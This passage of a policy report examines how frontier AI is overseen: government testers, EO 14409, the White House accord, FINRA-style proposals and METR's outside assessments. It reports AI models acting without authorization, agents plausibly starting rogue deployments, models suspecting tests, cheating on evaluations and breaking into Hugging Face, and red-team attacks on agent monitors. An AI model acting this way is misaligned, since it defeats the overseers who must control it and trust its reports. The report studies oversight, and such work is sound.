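UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies serious risks from advanced AI and advises the government. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding. In 2025 it reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI industry.

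The institute's access to models depends on agreements with the companies. In April 2024, five months after Sunak announced the companies' cooperation, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Access then improved, and by December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. It publishes research, summaries of some of its tests, and Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run evaluations. It tells developers privately about weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix what it finds.

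A tester that depends on AI companies' goodwill has a reason not to embarrass them, even if taxpayers fund it. UK AISI is willing to publish some bad news. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted without authorization during the institute's tests, but one case doesn't show how often it withholds such findings.

CAISI, its American counterpart, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its focus to national security and competition with China. It has published joint tests with UK AISI and assessments of Chinese models. Congress allowed it up to $10 million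 for 2024, which would have covered a year's pay for about ten high-quality AI engineers at the rate of roughly $1 million each that Thomas (2026) gives in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the resulting access as discretionary. A company grants it one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen has seen this from inside government as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Tabassi as NIST's chief AI advisor.

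### The June order and a ban that nobody had planned

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, EO 14409, that created another route for government testing. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and set a threshold.
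2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

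The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. But the tests cover only hacking, not deception or help with biological weapons. NIST, which houses the office with the most experience testing models, is only one of the bodies to be consulted. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

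That same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls anyway, forcing Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 after its release, as Thomas recounts. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first gave GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

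Developers therefore cannot treat the new route as purely voluntary. A company that declines to share a model under EO 14409 breaks no rule, but officials can use export controls if the model worries them. This gives the government leverage and also leaves developers without a published standard to meet.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. The White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

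In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 9, 2026), a coalition of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

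There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hacker could use them to learn what to try. But the public could safely know the procedure, including which companies take part, how long a test lasts and what happens if a model does alarmingly well.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem: the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, and no outsider with technical expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income. The agencies would still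 make the final decision. This would add some time and cost, but it would probably be the easiest improvement because the centers already work for the same agencies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In July the administration seemed to be moving towards a regulator. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a much lighter agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day.

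The text is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives several of its clauses word for word. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems;
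- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord says that one day "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

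The outside assessment in the third layer is close to a compliance audit, because the company designs the controls that the auditor checks. The reproduced text does not require the audit to happen before a model's release. The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

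The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but both omissions are plain from the accord's text.

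The board committee resembles the audit committees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required after Enron, but audit committees work alongside a public inspector and legal penalties, which the accord lacks.

The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

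CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has moved closer to the president. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News on November 8 (*AP sources*, 2026), the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

### Amodei's agency and Hassabis's industry body

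Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models, according to Axios. In aviation, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design, and the agency can ground the fleet later if it learns of a danger. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would need the agency's permission to release a model, which it does not need now.

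Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a rival plan on July 14. It would create an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of American stockbrokers. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous hacking and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules would cover every frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Most board members would be independent, and Hassabis would like some to be winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis told Axios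 that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

The case for starting with voluntary tests is that nobody yet knows how to test models well, and a bad compulsory test could block a harmless model. Somebody still has to decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, and if that decision needs the companies' agreement, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

Thomas, who proposed a body of this kind in April, supplies many of the details that Hassabis leaves out. Anyone with a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join, and models for internal use would also have to pass the tests. Staff would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests,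 and the agency would handle large fines and suspensions.

Bessent chose the SEC as supervisor, which has more experience of overseeing such bodies than anyone else but no expertise in weapons or hacking. Thomas would instead build the supervisor from the part of CAISI that tests models, and leave CAISI's standards work with NIST. This would need an act of Congress. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to let developers form a provisional body without breaking competition law.

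| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Against what standard | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government | Taxpayers | Its own tests | Voluntary | The developer decides |
| EO 14409 | Government | Taxpayers | Classified hacking tests | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Not public |
| White House accord | Auditor the developer picks | Developer | The developer's own controls | Not defined | A board committee oversees repairs |
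| Amodei's agency | Government | For Congress to decide | Federal rules | Could be a condition of release | No release |
| Hassabis's body | Industry body's staff | Industry | The body's own tests | Voluntary, later compulsory | Later, no release in the US |

### How FINRA works and what its record shows

FINRA, which took its present form in 2007, writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine them or expel people from the business. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA's budget of more than $1 billion a year comes mostly from fees, many of which depend on a firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties.

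FINRA does punish its members. In 2021 it imposed its largest penalty ever, ordering Robinhood, a popular trading app, to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for system failures that had locked them out of their accounts. The penalty came more than a year after the worst of the failures.

FINRA has missed some large frauds. Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a FINRA member, ran a scheme that collapsed in December 2008 with about $65 billion in fictitious balances. He had earlier sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Allen Stanford sold roughly $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a member firm. A committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The staff missed the fraud partly because they doubted that the certificates, which came from an offshore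 bank, were within their jurisdiction.

The SEC, a government agency, did no better in either case. It received detailed complaints about Madoff over 16 years, and its examiners suspected Stanford from 1997. These failures are therefore poor evidence for choosing an agency over an industry body, but they suggest that two layers of oversight can miss the same problem when each relies on the other.

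FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free database, which lets outsiders check on its work. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it in a 2019 study and found misconduct on the records of about 7 percent of financial advisers. Roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 percent found another in the industry within a year. The study can't show whether a government regulator would have removed more of them, but nobody could have done it without the published records. The White House accord does not create a similar public database.

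The comparison with AI is also weaker than its popularity suggests. FINRA mostly examines how brokers behave and doesn't approve each share or bond before they sell it. The body Hassabis proposes would spend most of its time testing models before release, a kind of review that FINRA hardly does. FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm matters much to its budget or rules, whereas an AI body would have perhaps ten.

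### Capture

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator may depend on the industry for money or information, or its staff may hope to work there later.

The obvious worry about a FINRA for AI is that the industry would fund it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, whose fees came from the borrowers they rated. The comparison is only partly fair, because a borrower could switch to a more lenient agency, whereas a developer would have to pay the AI body regardless of its findings. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when plants could no longer choose them, so a compulsory levy should remove a large part of the problem. Thomas would reduce the developers' influence further by charging companies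 that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A levy of 0.1 percent on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million, enough for 100 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. But some of the largest sellers, such as Google and Microsoft, also build models.

The board's composition is probably a greater danger than the funding. Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, but would also require a majority of the industry governors to approve each new independent governor. This is meant to find people the companies respect, but it would let the industry veto the governors who are supposed to keep it in check. Nguyen and colleagues also warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' interests shift over time and the board loses sight of the public.

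Thomas expects competition to help, because a developer that can easily comply with a rule will want it enforced against its rivals. That is plausible when one company is cutting corners, but if all of them want a weaker test, none has a reason to complain about the others.

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as "safe", while companies could fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organization RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. This guards against industry capture better than board seats do, but it needs a donor or legislature willing to pay for the standards indefinitely.

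A government agency can also rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because the company had more engineers who understood the plane. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed poor FAA oversight as well as Boeing. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, a power that no tester of AI models formally has, but it acted only after China, the EU and others had done so. An AI agency would depend even more on the companies' expertise, at least to begin with, and Congress rarely lets civil servants earn close to $1 million.

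### Politicized approvals and secret findings

A body that can block a model could do so for the wrong reasons. Its officials might favor a company whose chief executive is friendly with the president, or punish one whose chief executive is not. This risk is plausible, since Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models followed no published rule.

Thomas explains that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Making the agency independent, once the standard answer, would therefore give it less protection. Thomas argues that an industry body could recover some of that independence because the president couldn't fire its private board. The supervising agency would have to give reasons for changing the body's rules, and courts could review those reasons.

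This would protect the board's members better than it would protect their decisions. The supervisor would still approve the rules and the budget, and could veto new governors or take over enforcement. Courts may insist on that much control, because they limit how far Congress can hand public power to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A president who controlled the supervisor could therefore put a lot of pressure on the tester, but would have to do so through steps that leave a record.

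Secrecy makes political interference harder to detect, but some secrecy is unavoidable, because a tester that holds every company's unreleased models and knows how to misuse them would be a prime target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels set before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Public ratings would at least let people notice if two similar models were treated differently. EO 14409's framework provides no such ratings. Its trusted partners also invite suspicion, because the Federation of American Scientists found no published criteria for choosing them.

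### Advantages for the largest companies

Large developers may welcome regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. Members of an industry body would vote on its rules, and a rule that costs Google very little could put a startup out of business. The companies would also have an interest in where the membership threshold is set.

Thomas replies that taking part would cost little compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model, and Thomas would let the supervisor set the threshold. Members would elect the industry's governors, so no company would have a seat by right. This seems adequate for startups that train their own large models, but it does less for companies that build on models whose weights anyone can download. Under Thomas's plan, those companies would have no part in the industry body and could use a foreign model of this kind only if it had passed the tests.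 But the supervisor would set the rules for these models, so OpenAI and Google would have no vote on the rules for their cheapest competitors. The supervisor could also keep a register of models cleared at public expense, so that each firm wouldn't have to pay for its own test.

Other countries may object too. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and they propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. Google has suggested that each country test its own companies' models and recognize the others' results. That would suit Britain, which already has a testing body, better than countries without one.

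### Harms that a test before release would miss

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during the companies' own tests, and one of the models involved was only for internal use at OpenAI. A 30-day check before release would have come too late for that model or would not have happened at all. Thomas's rule that internal models must also pass would help, but a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so some risk arises before any test is possible.

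Other harms appear only after release. Users find ways around safeguards, and deployers connect a model to tools and data that the testers never had. A hiring product may reject disabled applicants because of how an employer set it up. Models may also behave better in tests than in use, and UK AISI has found that recent models often suspect when they are being tested. Nguyen and colleagues add that benchmarks quickly become too easy and that their results contain unreported errors. They would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model on one day, and would describe the early results as provisional. They would also fund studies of effects on rights such as privacy, which neither companies nor security agencies have much reason to test for.

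Supporters of a central tester can reasonably answer that it doesn't have to catch everything. If a model can help a novice make a virus, so can every product built on it, and testing the model once before release takes much less work than testing each product. After release, the danger may be impossible to undo, because nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. But discrimination by a hiring tool depends on the employer and leaves evidence in that employer's records, so an employment regulator is better placed to find it.

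## What outside assessors of frontier developers have been able to do

Private assessors have tested frontier models by invitation since 2023, and since 2025 some have also reviewed developers' arguments that their models are safe. No central tester with the power to block a release exists yet. METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic asked to review its hacking incidents, has published unusually detailed accounts of this work. Its staff have found errors and security holes that the companies had missed, but the companies have decided what METR could see and much of what it could publish.

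METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. METR therefore avoids the dependence on fees that made auditors in Gujarat report illegal pollution as legal, but it still depends on developers for access.

The table compares three of its assessments from 2026.

| | Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Pilot with four companies | Study of Anthropic's research speed |
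|---|---|---|---|
| When | March 6 to April 27 | February 16 to March 16 | August 12 to October 29 |
| Who was behind it | Anthropic supplied its report and METR reviewed it | METR, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part | METR, with Anthropic's agreement |
| Payment to METR | None | None | None |
| Access | Unpublished documents and written answers | Each company's best internal model, plus non-public information | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
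| Control over publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | Companies could redact their own information or leave unannounced | Anthropic could redact |
| Main finding | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not show it | AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" | Models improving about twice as fast as before |
| Known change by the developer | METR expected it to correct one claim | None | None |

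### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model able to do research by itself could advance work on weapons or more powerful AI faster than anyone could prepare for. Anthropic's usual tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

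METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes this survey in detail. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

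Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Participants were also told in the survey that it was a main input on "ruling out" a higher risk level, which might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

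METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a science. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. This was an adequacy assessment. A compliance auditor would have had no reason to make the same complaint, since Anthropic had done the survey it said it had.

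METR wrote two versions of its review, the second assuming that Anthropic would correct the claim about the participants. It also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and a "very unlikely" answer option. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the criticism came out in May.

### Four companies at once

A review of a company's own report is limited because the company has chosen the argument. METR built its own argument for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It asked whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

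METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months. The pilot covered whatever models the companies were running, including internal ones that a test before release would miss.

None of the four companies could veto the public report, which METR sent them only a week before publication. But METR acknowledges making concessions to get their cooperation. Any company could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly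 relevant".

Those choices seem defensible for a first attempt, since the alternative was probably no report. But customers and lawmakers would want to know which of the four was safest, and companies have less reason to improve if nobody ranks them.

### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

The third assessment, METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, had the best access and the most damaging redactions. It took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

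Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup.

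Access to private information mattered because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Brinsa reports, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was literally true, but "about 2" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

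METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic said that the removed details could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, because faster rivals would add to the danger under study, but a company would also say this to protect a commercial lead.

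A committee of the British House of Commons tried to get the full version of METR's report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4 and conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Letting a committee read the evidence in confidence would partly substitute for publication, if its members had a technical expert to read it for them.

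Two smaller episodes bear on independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. A member of the METR team also declined a job offer from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed both episodes and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no conflict of interest.

Bogen's tests of independence in the survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology concern what the assessor may see, ask and publish. Anthropic made the final decision on all three, though METR controlled its own methods and conclusions.

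Even so, the terms had improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another review published in October, was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the result. For the November study, Anthropic could redact material, but METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that the company was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Accenture has a large business helping clients adopt Claude, so it would have more to lose than METR from a quarrel with Anthropic.

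### Narrower work that led to repairs

None of the three assessments is known to have changed how a developer builds or releases models. Outsiders have had clearer practical effects when they looked for specific faults. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. An Anthropic employee had started that project. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

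A company can easily welcome this kind of work, because both sides can reproduce a security hole and closing it rarely delays a product. A finding that the company's whole case for safety is weak is harder to welcome, because engineers have nothing specific to fix and executives may see a reason to delay the product.

### Four levels of assurance

An outside assessment can therefore mean anything from reading a company's report to working in its offices for eleven weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for judging how much an audit is worth. Its lead author is Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI studies and promotes audits of frontier developers but does not carry them out. The paper's many co-authors come from universities, think tanks and several organizations that do assess AI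 companies, including METR and Apollo Research. Some of them would gain from a larger market for audits. The co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper.

The paper proposes audits that would both verify a developer's claims and judge its practices. They would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its protection against theft and how it makes decisions about safety. They would also cover the risk of emotional dependence on chatbots, which SB 53 leaves out.

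The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Some non-public information | The best of current practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Judge risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | Considerably more non-public information | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
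| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Deeper access, across systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Enough to check the company's account independently | Not yet feasible |

At each higher level, an auditor needs more kinds of access, including to the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of its decisions, and staff for interviews. Suppose a developer says that it tested the same model it is now selling. At the first level, the auditor accepts this. At the fourth, the auditor would need a way to verify it even if the company's engineers were trying to hide that they had swapped models, and nobody has a reliable method for that. Such certainty would matter most for treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat.

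*Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR (2025) received the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what Anthropic was withholding. The 2026 study of research speed went further by using staff interviews and unpublished data, and probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The dropped check on computing power would have brought it closer to AAL-2.

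Most assessments fall well short of this. Surveying the field in December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as any paying customer. Companies sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the contracts were private and varied each time. Assessors usually tested a model once, although the company might update it soon afterwards. They examined models much more than safeguards or management, and only a few developers took part.

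Under one proposal, each audit finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. An audit of a model's filters, for example, would lapse when the developer changed the filters. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests that the company picked. Private firms would do most of the work under public supervision, partly to keep one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

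### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, sees outside assessment as a supplement to the developers' own work. Its August 2025 technical report on third-party assessments gives three main uses for them: confirming a company's results, testing those results in a different way, and supplying expertise the company lacks. On this view, a developer commissions an assessment when it expects to learn something. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want audits to serve people who do not trust the developer, and those people get little from an assessment that the developer can choose not to commission.

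The companies' fear that outsiders with deep access will attract thieves has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, others probed its servers and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds the secrets of four large companies needs defenses nearly as good as theirs. Working on a company's premises reduces the problem but makes it easier for the company to supervise the assessor.

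### No test shows that a model is safe

Even with better access, assessors would have no agreed way to measure what they are looking for. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts, four of whom worked for AI developers. The experts disagreed about which methods were best, and warned that a developer could get a flattering score by choosing its tests or by training the model on the test questions. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model fails, the tester may have asked in the wrong way.

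In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An alignment benchmark (a test of whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants outsiders to behave more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

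METR came fairly close to this in August with its own investigation of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Cotra says METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. The November study of Anthropic fell well short because Anthropic owned the evidence.

Cotra's point is a strong argument against certificates that declare a model safe, but a weaker one against audits of plain facts. An auditor doesn't need a science of alignment to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, secured its model weights as it described, or counted its survey answers correctly.

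### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty for assessors is that a model may suspect it is being tested. In tests UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model can consider this possibility without being convinced of it, and may behave the same way regardless, but an auditor can't assume that it behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test.

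Excluding tests in which the model expressed suspicion could greatly weaken an auditor's evidence. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehavior can normally say, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate in such situations is below about 0.3 percent. If the model expressed suspicion in 96 percent of the tests, only 40 remain, and the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 7 percent. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 could be unusual cases and the model might have had suspicions that it did not write down.

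More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. One alternative is to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI let METR do this for GPT-5, and METR used another AI to search the reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the assessors found deliberate underperformance unlikely but caught many cases of cheating on the tests. They also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for confidence that the results were not misleading. Reading a model's reasoning works only while models write down what they are thinking, and ordinary customers usually can't see the full reasoning.

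Assessors can also study what models do when nobody is testing them. Under METR's proposal for assessing loss of control, an assessor starts with incidents from a company's own daily use of AI and considers whether training may have hidden signs of something worse. The assessor then examines whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm without being caught. Attacking the monitoring system is one way to test this, and it doesn't require knowing what the model intends. Both steps require records and systems that only the developer has. An auditor who can only use the finished product will learn less as models get better at spotting tests.

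### Few assessors, and none that can insist

The work needs few people. A study that takes two and a half people eleven weeks uses about half a year of one person's time. If ten developers each had three such studies twice a year, the work would take roughly 32 full-time assessors. Even that many would be hard to find, because they must understand frontier training, keep secrets and turn down the developers' salaries. The developers also recruit from the same small group, as the job offer to METR's team member shows.

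METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is less of an obstacle for it than it was. Other assessors lack such funding and may have to sell their services to the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. It also suggests that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers jointly fund a public check on the quality of audits. The Frontier Model Forum already has a pooled fund for safety research, which companies and philanthropists started in 2023 with more than $10 million. Such a pool weakens the link between a developer's money and an assessor's verdict, provided the donors do not choose the projects.

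Pooled funding does not change assessors' dependence on developers for access. METR criticized Anthropic's redactions while acknowledging that doing so could affect its future access to companies. A smaller group with one client might have kept quiet. In the United States, a developer can currently stop inviting an assessor it dislikes, and a developer that has never invited one only has to explain why in its transparency report.

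### Researchers whom nobody invited

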